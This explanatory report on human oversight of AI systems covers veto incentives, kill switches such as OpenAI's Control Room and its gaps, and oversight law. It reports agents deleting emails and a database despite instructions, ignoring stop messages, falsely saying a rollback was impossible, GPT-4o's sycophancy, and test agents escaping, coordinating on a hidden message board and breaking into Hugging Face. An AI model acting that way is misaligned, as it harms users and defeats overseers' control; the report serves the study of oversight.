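Epistemic access doesn't require complete knowledge, but overseers must know enough to recognise the risk and choose a response. For example, a user who sees a one-line command to delete three branches can reject it with a keypress, but has no good reason to do so if the screen doesn't show that a colleague owns one of them.

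Self-control means being able to decide on a course of action and follow it through. A reflex can qualify, such as hitting the stop button when a robot is about to injure a worker. Someone who is severely sleep-deprived or whose job is too dull may lack self-control. Sterz and colleagues imagine a person overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, in a job so uneventful that a normal person can't help daydreaming. This person has full authority to intervene, but will probably miss the moment to do so because of how the company designed the job.

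Fitting intentions are easiest to overlook, since employers tend to assume them. An overseer with racist views could override an admissions system to rank applicants of colour lower. More often, an overseer has two roles that conflict. A personnel manager may have to check a hiring system for unfairness and also invite only the best candidates. If the only way to correct an unfair ranking is to invite people who look weaker on paper, the manager has a professional reason to leave the ranking as it is.

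The conditions overlap with the five preconditions of Gaube and colleagues, and the psychologist Markus Langer co-wrote both papers. They are definitions, not findings. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much power or knowledge is sufficient, because the answer differs by setting, so two people can accept the whole scheme and still disagree about whether a particular overseer is effective. The scheme is more useful for diagnosing why oversight fails, since a broken stop button and an operator who doesn't want to press it need different remedies.

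### Why people leave a veto unused

An operator with working controls and good information may still have personal reasons not to stop a system. Suppose an undetected fault would cost a company $1 million and a stop costs $20,000. The company should want a stop whenever the chance of a real fault is above 2% (20,000 ÷ 1,000,000). The operator pays neither sum but faces a manager's displeasure for a needless stop or a missed fault. If they expect equal trouble in both cases, they protect themselves best by stopping the system only when a fault is more likely than not. When the chance is between 2% and 50%, the company would want a stop but the operator has a reason to wait. The operator's threshold would fall to 2% only if a missed fault brought them 49 times as much trouble as a needless stop.

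Operators probably find it even harder to use their authority to stop a system because colleagues can see the time lost to a halt but may not see the disaster it prevented. They may therefore judge a necessary halt to be as needless as a false alarm.

Overriding a system also takes more explaining than accepting its output. Sterz and colleagues suggest that overseers who have to file a report after each override may let a bad output stand if they think they have no good explanation for rejecting it. This would matter most for unanticipated outputs, where the operator often has only a suspicion and no rule to cite. Having to report overrides might also make overseers more attentive. Sterz and colleagues present both effects as hypotheses.

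Some evidence suggests that people override machines even when they face obstacles to doing so. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), cited by Sterz and colleagues, examined a child-maltreatment hotline whose staff used a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. The staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval. They had other information about each family, which may be how they recognized the errors.

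Output targets also discourage overrides. If a reviewer needs three minutes to approve a change and 30 minutes to reject one and write up the reasons, each rejection takes as long as ten approvals, so a reviewer with a daily quota will soon feel pressure to approve.

Operators also need someone they can take their doubts to. Otherwise they have to choose between stopping the system entirely on their own responsibility and doing nothing, and a nervous employee will often do nothing. Knight Capital's technology staff were in a similar position in 2012, with no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. A colleague on call gives the operator a third choice, although calling uses up part of the intervention window.

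Companies can't solve this by removing all consequences for overrides, because people sometimes trust a system too little and override accurate outputs. Sterz and colleagues even mention employees who overrule a machine to feel needed. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) proposes motivating overseers instead, by designing a job they find meaningful and identify with. That may make good intentions more likely, but it won't remove a conflict of interest.

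### Twenty seconds per target

The best-known allegation that a human veto had little practical effect concerns the Israeli army's bombing of Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), published by +972 Magazine and Local Call, describes an AI-based system of that name and draws on the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. According to *Israel’s reported use of AI in its Gaza war* (Meyer, 2024), Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from one to 100 for how closely they resembled known militants, and listed as many as 37,000 people as suspects.

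The officers told Abraham that in the first weeks the army let them adopt Lavender's lists without having to check why someone was listed or look at the underlying intelligence. One officer described spending about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male. The officers knew that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

If Lavender marked 37,000 people and was wrong about one in ten, it wrongly marked about 3,700. Checking that a target is male can catch only the cases where the system picked a woman. Ten officers spending 20 seconds on each name would finish the list in about two and a half eight-hour days. At ten minutes a name, they would need 77 days. An army that wanted thousands of targets quickly would therefore have needed many more reviewers to check them carefully. Ynetnews quotes an intelligence officer on the demand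 for targets: "They were always pressuring us".

The army rejected this account in a statement to The Guardian, published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). It denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". It added that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions.

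None of Abraham's sources is named, and Meyer could not verify their accounts. The evidence that such a tool exists is stronger. Human Rights Watch (2024) cites a February 2023 presentation in which the head of AI at Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence division, described using machine learning "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes that this was Lavender or a tool built on the same technology, which is hard to reconcile with the army's denial. But it could not document when and where the army used such tools. It also argues that the system relies heavily on guesswork because it learns from a few labelled suspects and a large unlabelled population, so the 10% figure may be too low.

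The two accounts are compatible on the central point. Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless?*, notes that the army did not explicitly deny the 20-second reviews, and suggests that it was describing how the process is supposed to work while the officers were describing what they did. The air force announced 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. Elliott roughly estimates that ten military lawyers were on duty at a time, which would have left each of them about 17 minutes per target if they did nothing else.

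In a reply below the article, a former military lawyer named Cox challenges that estimate, objecting that not every target needs a lawyer's review and that Elliott relies uncritically on anonymous sources. The objection weakens the argument based on the number of lawyers, but it matters less to the 20-second figure, which concerned the intelligence officers who approved the names.

Under the four conditions, an officer in the position Abraham describes had causal power, because the officer could refuse a target. But with 20 seconds and no raw intelligence, the officer had almost no epistemic access, and the demand for more targets discouraged care. The army's directive to examine each target independently doesn't settle whether this happened, because it establishes only a formal veto. Records of how long the reviews took and how many targets the officers rejected would come much closer to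 settling it, but the army gave neither figure in its statement. If the system was wrong in a tenth of cases, reviewers who caught its errors would have rejected about one target in ten.

### What happens when nobody is sure

An operator facing a strange output often runs out of time before deciding what to do. What happens then depends on the system's default. An agent behind an approval gate waits until someone approves its action, but an agent under live monitoring usually carries on unless someone stops it, so it keeps running through every doubt, delay and unanswered phone call.

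OpenAI set a different default for some of its own work in August 2026, after one of its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a procedure that begins with software that inspects the model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text that a model produces. This software passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which check the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to defeat safeguards.

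OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system flagging such activity. If the model has probably violated a critical security boundary, the alert gets the highest priority and pages the safety, security and research teams. The teams then have 30 minutes to investigate. Unless they can conclusively determine that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

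The opposite rule would let the activity continue unless the teams could prove it was dangerous. The two rules differ only when the teams can't reach a firm conclusion. Suppose that 4 of 100 alerts are real, and that in half an hour the teams clear 70 of the 96 false ones, confirm 2 of the 4 real ones, and remain unsure about the other 28.

| | Pause unless the alert is shown to be false | Continue unless danger is proved |
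|---|---|---|
| Dangerous runs paused | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Harmless runs paused | 26 of 96 | 0 of 96 |

OpenAI's rule stops two more dangerous runs here but adds 26 needless pauses. That trade is worthwhile if letting one dangerous run continue does more harm than 13 needless pauses. It very likely does for a model with advanced hacking skills, since pausing a training run mostly wastes time and computing power. The same default would be a poor choice for a system that is dangerous to stop, such as automated insulin delivery.

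The rule also requires an engineer who lets a run continue after an unresolved alert to show why the alert was false, while one who pauses the run has followed instructions. At least on paper, that should remove much of the fear of making a needless stop.

The default is somewhat weaker than it looks, however, because the pause isn't automatic. The teams are "expected" to order it, and OpenAI doesn't explain what happens if nobody answers the page or the teams disagree. The research team may also have a conflict of roles, since it could be deciding whether to interrupt its own experiment. Paging two other teams should help, provided that no team leaves the decision to the others.

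OpenAI's rule can also be too slow. If both half-hours run their full length, the activity can continue for an hour after the monitoring system first flags it. Knight Capital's staff saw the problem almost as soon as the market opened, so a 30-minute limit on their investigation would have ended the roughly 45 minutes of trading only about 15 minutes early. The rule suits harm that builds up over hours, but faster harm needs an automatic block.

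The rule covers training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as OpenAI's Sol use tools, and all tool use by its more capable Astra. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. The rule is company policy, so OpenAI can relax it.

### What the law requires

Legislators have concentrated on making sure that people can stop AI systems. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output in any particular situation. Finally, they must be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state",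 which matters for systems that are dangerous to stop abruptly.

These duties do not apply yet. Article 14 was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm A&O Shearman (2026). The rules for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring and policing now apply from 2 December 2027 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, they apply from August 2028 (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*).

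Once it applies, Article 14 should guarantee most of what Sterz and colleagues call causal power, and a fair amount of epistemic access. Article 26(2) requires organisations that use high-risk systems to give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An employer could satisfy much of this and still have overseers who never use their veto. Article 14 sets no minimum time for a review and does not protect an employee who stops a system and turns out to be wrong. Sterz and colleagues find almost nothing in Article 14 that corresponds to fitting intentions, although they expect the Act's heavy penalties to encourage compliance.

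The required measures also apply only "as appropriate and proportionate to the circumstances", so courts and standards bodies will have to decide what effective oversight means in each case. Many systems fall outside the article. A personal agent that renumbers lecture notes is unlikely to count as high-risk, and the Act exempts AI used exclusively for military purposes, which would exclude a system like Lavender.

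In the United States, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the House on 23 July 2026. They argue that no law currently requires developers to keep a working means of intervening in their most powerful models. The announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), cites the Hugging Face break-in and a case in which the Commerce Department had to use an export law to shut down two Anthropic models.

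The bill would cover AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, from companies that sell access to them and earn at least $500 million a year from them. These companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. They would report serious incidents within 15 days. After determining that a serious incident had occurred, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime or risk a fine of up to $20 million a day. As under OpenAI's rule, the system would stay off by default during a dispute.

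The bill's definition of an incident includes interfering with a lawful shutdown instruction, hiding an action from a monitor, and pursuing a goal that the developer or operator did not intend, whether or not anyone has been hurt. The government could therefore act before a catastrophe. But the definition excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", so it might not cover the sponsors' leading example, the model that broke into Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the model had been undergoing a test. A lawyer could argue that the test ended when the model escaped, since the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment.

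The bill also wouldn't ensure that the switch works. It requires companies to maintain a technical capability to stop their models, but it sets no time limit for a stop to take effect and doesn't require drills. A technical defect that breaches the rules would not count as a violation if the company corrected it within 30 days of discovering it, so a company whose switch failed when it was needed might escape a fine by repairing it afterwards. The Secretary could close some of these gaps when writing the detailed rules. The bill doesn't address who inside the company may order a stop, or what happens to an employee who does.

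In late November 2026 the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, by then the incoming chair of the House Democratic caucus, wanted Congress to pass it before the new members took their seats in January.

### Whether a human overseer makes things worse

Some critics think that requiring a human overseer can do harm. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies from around the world. Research suggests that people mostly can't catch an algorithm's mistakes, although these policies assume they can. Having a person present still reassures the public and the officials buying the system, and lets agencies and vendors shift responsibility to the staff who use it. Green argues that a duty of oversight can therefore legitimise a faulty system that nobody should have deployed.

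The claim that people miss errors is well supported, for example by the physicians who went along with a failing AI. The claim about legitimacy is harder to test, because it depends on what agencies would have done without the reassurance. Some would have bought the same system and assigned nobody to check it.

Green does not propose removing people from the process, but would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that its planned form of oversight works, then submit both to public review. This applies the logic of OpenAI's default to deployment, since the system stays off until someone has shown that the safeguard works. Sterz and colleagues agree that the evidence is mixed, but warn against giving up on human oversight because of it. They point to designs that make better use of people, such as software that decides alone only when a single answer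 is plausible and otherwise gives a person a short list of options. This has made decisions more accurate for certain tasks.

Madeleine Clare Elish's objection is about what happens to the overseer afterwards. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes a role that fits the Uber operator in Tempe. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the people inside, a moral crumple zone protects the technological system and its makers at the expense of the nearest person. An employee who has to approve 500 commands a day is in much the same position.

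A common reply is that somebody has to answer for what a machine does, and naming a person keeps responsibility traceable. Without a named person, each party can blame another, or the software. Human Rights Watch makes a related complaint that military AI often lacks the documentation that would help apportion responsibility. A named overseer gives investigators someone to question and a decision to examine, and may also take more care.

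The reply is sound only if the named person could have acted differently. Sterz and colleagues hold that someone is morally responsible for reducing a risk only if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control. If an employer withholds these and names someone on the form anyway, the record leads investigators to the wrong person. Being named may not make that person more careful either. *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of a simulated drone crash, reports that overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash, than overseers with a meaningful choice.

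Several people can be responsible for the same failure, as both the operator and Uber were in Tempe. A record meant to keep responsibility traceable should therefore also name whoever set the conditions of the review. If Abraham's sources are right, somebody in the Israeli army decided that officers did not have to look at the raw intelligence, and Human Rights Watch cites reports that officers set the score above which a person became a target. The people who made those choices had more time and information than an officer who had 20 seconds to review each name.

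## What a stop order does and what it leaves running

Someone with the authority to step in who has decided to do so still has to choose what to do to the system. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a case that shows how much the choices differ. After a trial in Anthropic's own offices, the company's vending-machine agent ran a machine at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, where it lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

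Anyone supervising the machine could have overridden a single output by cancelling the fish order and letting the agent go on selling drinks. They could have paused the agent, checked its prices and let it continue with its records intact, or stopped it for good. They could have rolled back the model or its instructions to an earlier version. They could also have tried to undo an effect, for instance by asking for the console back.

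| Intervention | What it changes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Overriding one output | That output | An agent that may do the same thing again |
| Pausing | All activity, for now | Half-finished work, and the cause of the problem |
| Stopping | All activity, for good | Half-finished work, and everything the agent has already done |
| Rolling back the model | What the system does from now on | Everything the newer version did |
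| Undoing an effect | The damage itself | An agent that may cause it again |

Repairing damage requires undoing what the system did, but that doesn't prevent more damage. People therefore often have to stop the system first and then undo its effects. If Summer Yue had restored her emails while her agent was still running, it might have deleted them again.

The word "rollback" can be confusing because rolling back a database restores lost data, while rolling back a model changes only what it does next. The earlier model may also perform worse. Anthropic's first version of the shop had also lost money, and later models and better oversight tools had substantially improved its performance in the company's offices, so rolling back could have put a worse model in charge.

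A needless pause is usually the least expensive mistake of the five. If a needless stop throws away $200 of work and a needless pause costs $10 of somebody's time, a pause is justified at a twentieth of the suspicion needed for a stop. This is a good reason for OpenAI's arrangement for its long-running model, in which a monitor pauses the session and the user decides whether to resume it.

### Why a stop has to leave a safe state

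A stop order halts a system at whatever point it has reached. Suppose an agent is moving 10,000 customer records to a new database by copying each record and then deleting the original. If someone stops it after 6,000, neither database is complete, and a customer's record may be missing from the one the staff are using. If the agent had taken the company's website offline for the move, the website stays offline.

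Stopping the agent is still right if it is corrupting the records as it goes, but the person who stops it has to know what condition it will leave things in and be ready to deal with that. Knight Capital had the same problem on a larger scale. When its router stopped sending orders, the firm still held several billion dollars' worth of unwanted stock positions, and it kept losing money until it closed them.

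Engineers can choose a safe state in advance for a machine with a narrow job. A self-driving car that cannot continue can slow down and pull over, and many insulin pumps go back to a preset dose rate when their automation stops. Databases can group several changes into a "transaction", so that either all of them take effect or none do. This is harder for an agent that chooses its own steps, because its designers don't know what it will be doing when it is stopped. A stop that is safe while it reads files may be harmful while it changes passwords.

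### How OpenAI's Control Room works

On 9 November 2026, OpenAI announced Control Room, a system that tracks the jobs using AI models across the company's research computers and can cut off any of those jobs. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes three parts. The workload is the job itself, such as a training experiment or an evaluation. The inference engine is the model running on its chips and producing output. The Control Room service determines whether a job may keep receiving that output.

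ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) sets out the sequence:

1. A researcher starts a job. The job's code registers with Control Room, links the job to an approved safety case (a documented argument that the work is safe enough to do), and receives a job identifier.
2. The code attaches this identifier to every request for model output.
3. Before the engine fulfils a request, it checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission to run.
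4. If it does, the engine runs the model and returns the output to the job.
5. If a person or a monitoring system orders a stop, Control Room marks the identifier as stopped.
6. The job's code can go on sending requests, but the engine refuses them.

An agent needs new model output for each decision, so it cannot choose another action once the engine refuses its requests. A job may use several models on several engines, and one engine may serve several jobs. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* explains that the stop applies to the identifier, so it blocks the job on every engine. Other jobs on those engines can carry on. OpenAI can use the system to pause jobs as well as stop them, according to the announcement reproduced in Infostart's *35 másodperc alatt állíthatja le az elszabaduló AI-t az OpenAI új rendszere* (2026).

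OpenAI put the check for a stop order in the small number of programs that run the models, because nearly all the jobs depend on them and the check works there even if a job's code is broken. If each research team had built a stop button into its own code instead, a bug could have disabled it just when someone needed it, since many teams write that code and change it often. An agent with access to the code might also have altered it.

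### Where the 35 seconds come from

OpenAI says a job can keep making progress for at most 35 seconds after a stop order. It attributes the delay to caching, which means keeping a recent answer and reusing it. An engine that handled 1,000 requests a second for one job would need 35,000 answers from Control Room in 35 seconds if it asked afresh each time, but only one if it stored the answer. But an approval stored just before the stop remains valid until it expires.

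If caching accounts for the whole delay and each engine stores its own approvals, a stop order would reach a job on one engine at a random point in the life of its stored approval, so the job would take an average of 17.5 seconds to stop. A job spread over ten engines would continue until the last approval expired, about 32 seconds on average (35 × 10/11). Large jobs would therefore usually take close to the 35-second maximum to stop.

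OpenAI is working to reduce the delay to zero. Shorter-lived approvals would shorten it, but halving their life would double the number of checks. Control Room could instead send each stop order straight to the engines. Messages can get lost, though, so the engines would probably still need approvals that expire.

Control Room is also fail-closed. If the service breaks down or someone disables it, the engines reject every request until it is working again. An attacker or model that knocked out the service would therefore cut off its own access to the engines. But an ordinary software fault could halt research across the company.

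Failing closed doesn't help if an engine never checks. OpenAI therefore searches continuously for engines that someone has started without Control Room, by accident or on purpose. CIOL notes that OpenAI has published no independent assessment showing that it has blocked every way of doing this.

### What the 35 seconds leave out

The 35 seconds begin when Control Room receives the order, so they measure only the time to carry out a decision. That can be a small part of the total response time. Two months earlier, in September 2026, an OpenAI research model in training reached an external chatbot through a gap in its internet restrictions. The monitoring system raised an alert about 12 minutes after the request, according to CIOL, and a person acknowledged it about three minutes later. Someone stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours after the alert, about two hours later than OpenAI's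 30-minute rule would have allowed, if the rule covered this run.

The episode lasted about 162 minutes from the request to the stop. If Control Room had existed and people had taken just as long to decide, its 35 seconds would have come at the end of those 162 minutes. If the monitor had ordered the stop when it raised the alert, the run would have ended after less than 13 minutes. Nearly all the benefit would have come from letting the monitor order the stop, which Control Room allows when a problem looks serious enough.

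The delay arose because people expected the run to stop automatically. When it didn't, they became unsure whether it was supposed to, according to an OpenAI passage quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. The Volvo drivers who waited for the car to steer around the obstacle made a similar mistake. When a run is still going, a reviewer can easily assume that somebody has allowed it.

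Control Room also leaves the surrounding process running. The job's code can keep working after the engine has refused it, and so can any command the model has already issued. If an agent under Control Room had started a deletion like the one that followed the Windows junctions, blocking the model would not have interrupted it, because the command needed no further model output. The deletion would have finished in under two minutes unless someone ended the process carrying it out.

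A stop also cannot call back anything that has left the company's computers. The research model had already sent its question to the external chatbot, and the false murder tip in Philadelphia could not be recalled once Claude had submitted the form. A stop achieves more if the job had few ways to affect the outside world. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it now believes that the responsible approach is to train its most advanced models with no live internet access.

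The system covers OpenAI's research, not ChatGPT. OpenAI says it can already take public models offline quickly, but Diario TI points out that the company gives no times. OpenAI has also not said how often it has used Control Room to stop a job, or how many of those stops were false alarms. The 35-second limit is plausible because it follows from how the system works, but a company planning for emergencies would also want to know the time from the first bad action to the last.

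### Why typing "stop" may not stop an agent

A person running an agent at home has no Control Room. Summer Yue, who raced to her computer when her veto failed in practice, had started cautiously. She told her agent, OpenClaw, to suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026). It had worked this way for weeks on a small test inbox, but when she connected it to her much larger main inbox, it deleted more than 200 emails.

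The screenshots she posted, which Willison (2026) reproduces, show her asking the agent what it was doing and repeatedly trying to stop it while it kept issuing commands. One command, which the agent labelled a "nuclear option", was to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of emails to keep. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, she could not stop it until she ended all the processes on the computer running it. The emails may not have been permanently lost, because services such as Gmail usually keep messages in the trash for 30 days.

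The most likely reason the agent ignored her original instruction is context compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a long session reaches that limit, the agent's program replaces the earlier part with a summary, which may omit something important. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the size of Yue's main inbox probably triggered this. Yue was not certain of the whole explanation. She had earlier deleted every instruction she could find that told the agent to be proactive, but thought she might have missed one.

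Compaction can't easily explain why the agent also ignored the messages she sent during the deletion, since those were new. An agent's program repeatedly sends the conversation to the model, runs the command the model produces, and adds the result to the conversation. A message from the user is just more text in that conversation, and some programs hold it back until the current round of work is over. Even after receiving the message, the model may produce another command, and the program will run it.

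A typed "stop" is therefore a request that the model may or may not follow. Ending the process breaks the loop, so nothing is left to run the commands. Withdrawing the agent's credentials, the passwords or digital keys that let it into an account, makes the email service refuse its commands whatever the model produces. In Control Room, the engine likewise withholds something the job needs, which requires no cooperation from the model or the job's code.

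A stop button can work the same way if the program acts on it directly instead of passing it to the model. Users often can't tell from the screen whether it does. Yue might have been able to stop the agent from her phone by disabling its key to the AI model or removing its access to her email in her account settings. But she would have had to think of this and find the right page while her emails were disappearing. Even then, some services keep accepting a key they have already issued until it expires, which can take an hour. This has the same cause as Control Room's 35-second delay.

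A user also has to check that the stop has worked. In *Unexpected Behavior in Background Responses API*, posted on a Microsoft support site, Jha (2025) described sending a long background request to one of OpenAI's models and cancelling it within a second. The status changed to "cancelled", but a few minutes later it read "completed". This is one user's report, and the only consequence was an unwanted answer. If the request had gone to an agent that was sending emails, a user who trusted the first status would have left while the agent sent the rest.

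After the deletion, Yue's agent wrote that it had broken her instruction and that it wouldn't happen again. This gave little assurance, because the message was just more text, like the instruction that had already failed to control the agent.

### The database that could be restored

Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, had a similar experience in July 2025. He was building an application with Replit, an online service whose AI agent writes and runs code, and posting about the project on X. On the ninth day the agent deleted the application's production database, which held live records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

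Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning that nobody was to change anything without permission. Companies often enforce a freeze by removing people's ability to make changes. Lemkin only instructed the agent not to change anything and left its access to the database in place, so the freeze was no more binding than Yue's request to wait.

When Lemkin asked about recovering the data, the agent said a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. The agent may have been guessing, since a model can confidently describe a recovery system it has never checked. Someone who believed the agent might have spent weeks rebuilding the records by hand.

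Even a successful rollback can lose data. If the deletion happened at noon and the service restores a copy from 9 a.m., three hours of new records are missing, and somebody has to find out which ones. The rollback can also bring back a fault that someone fixed after the copy was made.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. The company began separating the database agents use during development from the live one. It also started work on a mode in which the agent can discuss and plan but not change anything. Both measures limit what the agent can do, so neither depends on it following an instruction.

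### Withdrawing a model that the public is using

When a company changes a model that millions of people use, the people who see the bad output usually can't reverse the change. The company has to collect reports, decide whether they describe a real fault and agree on what to do. In two cases from 2025, these steps took longer than the technical work.

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users and agreed with them too readily, even when they described harmful plans or showed signs of distress. According to the account OpenAI published on 2 May, the company monitored early use and feedback for two days and realized by Sunday that something was wrong.

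Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. This stopgap reduced much of the problem without replacing the model. On Monday the company began rolling back to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. OpenAI had needed more than two days to recognise the fault and agree to act, and a few hours to apply the stopgap.

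OpenAI could also have noticed the problem before the release, because some of its expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the standard tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, so it gave these results more weight than the testers' impressions. It later called this the wrong decision.

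The fault also made the usual warning signs unreliable. People may rate a model higher when it flatters them, so the figures that would normally reveal a bad update could have made this one look like a success. No single flattering answer looks like an emergency, so OpenAI had to recognise a pattern across many private conversations and be confident enough in it to give up whatever improvements the update had brought.

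The failure of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, was much easier to see. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI changed some code that supplied instructions to Grok's account on X. The account began publicly posting antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler. xAI disabled it about 16 hours later.

In its apology, xAI said the change had brought back old instructions that made Grok echo the tone and views of the posts it was replying to, including extremist ones. The model had not changed, so the company only had to switch off the account's replies and didn't need to restore an older model.

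Part of those 16 hours fell at night in California, when fewer xAI staff were probably watching. xAI said it noticed the posts on the morning of 8 July. If that means between 6 a.m. and noon, it took another three to nine hours to disable the account, in mid-afternoon. Working out the cause can easily take that long, but xAI didn't need to know it to stop the posts.

Switching off the account prevented new posts, and xAI deleted many of the old ones, but people had already copied and shared them. OpenAI could do even less about what GPT-4o had told people. The rollback changed later answers but couldn't undo what users had already done with the model's encouragement.

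## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of July 2026 from the responders' side

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Hugging Face's staff could see an intruder but didn't know whose it was, while OpenAI's staff, who could have stopped the agents, didn't know they had broken in anywhere. When GPT-4o and Grok went wrong, the company that ran the model could both see the bad output and withdraw it.

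OpenAI's August 2026 technical report and Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) let readers follow the responders' decisions almost day by day. The responders had to notice and interpret what was happening, escalate it to someone who could act, and finally contact another company.

| Date | What people saw | What they did | Step that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The news did not reach the people who led the response in July | Escalating |
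| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged agents scanning OpenAI's research network | On-call staff traced this to a test and advised that the test need not stop | Interpreting, and perhaps authority |
| 5–6 July | An outage led OpenAI's responders to an unauthorised administrator account | They rebuilt the affected service, and the tests resumed on 7 July | Interpreting and escalating |
| 9–13 July | Hugging Face received scattered alerts; OpenAI was unaware | Hugging Face cut the intruder's access on 13 July | Noticing |
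| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced the breach | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected | Contact |
| 19 July | A tool at OpenAI flagged unusual account activity at 12:03 UTC | Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37 UTC | Interpreting, which took hours |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | It contacted Hugging Face, and the two companies made the connection | None |

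### Three warnings before the break-in

In late May, about six weeks before the break-in, the team noticed that agents meant to work alone were leaving notes for one another and that some had reached the internet. OpenAI has not explained why the matter went no further. The notes may have looked like a curiosity, since OpenAI trains its models to cooperate in other settings and a request for a missing file harms nobody. The internet access was harder to dismiss, because the test environment was meant to prevent it.

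On 27 June, the on-call staff traced the scanning behind the alert to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks, and found that its agents were using the message board. They then advised that the run need not stop. OpenAI gives no reason. The staff may have felt that the source explained the alert, since a test of hacking skill is bound to produce activity that looks like hacking. But the source didn't show whether the agents were staying inside the test.

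It may also have been unclear who could stop the run. The staff "advised", and OpenAI doesn't say who made the decision or who could have overruled them. It now plans to clarify who decides whether to pause a run, isolate a system or approve a restart, which suggests that people did not know this well enough in June.

Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy activity brought down the internal service that hosted their message board. The next day, responders discovered that someone or something had gained administrator control of it. They took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the weaknesses they had found and put a rebuilt version online. The tests resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet again, and by that afternoon they had a new message board.

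The responders dealt quickly and competently with a software fault, and OpenAI then restarted the agents that had exploited it. In terms of situation awareness, the responders perceived the damage and understood how it had happened, but didn't foresee that the agents would look for another way through.

Accounts differ on whether OpenAI shut the message board down deliberately. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had discovered the messages and ended the operation in early July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published about three weeks later, the rebuild cleared the board only as a side effect, and the leaders of the response did not know how significant it was or even that it existed. OpenAI's account is probably the right one, because it is more detailed and less flattering to the company. It also fits the quick restart, since leaders who knew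 the agents had been cooperating would have had reason to check whether they did so again. The leaders lacked this information even though on-call staff had found the board eight days earlier.

### A weekend of alerts at Hugging Face

The agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's systems at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. The attack lasted four and a half days counting from 9 July, which includes what the agents did elsewhere before entering Hugging Face, or two and a half days counting only their time inside it. Descriptions of its length differ for this reason, as Dubach explains in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

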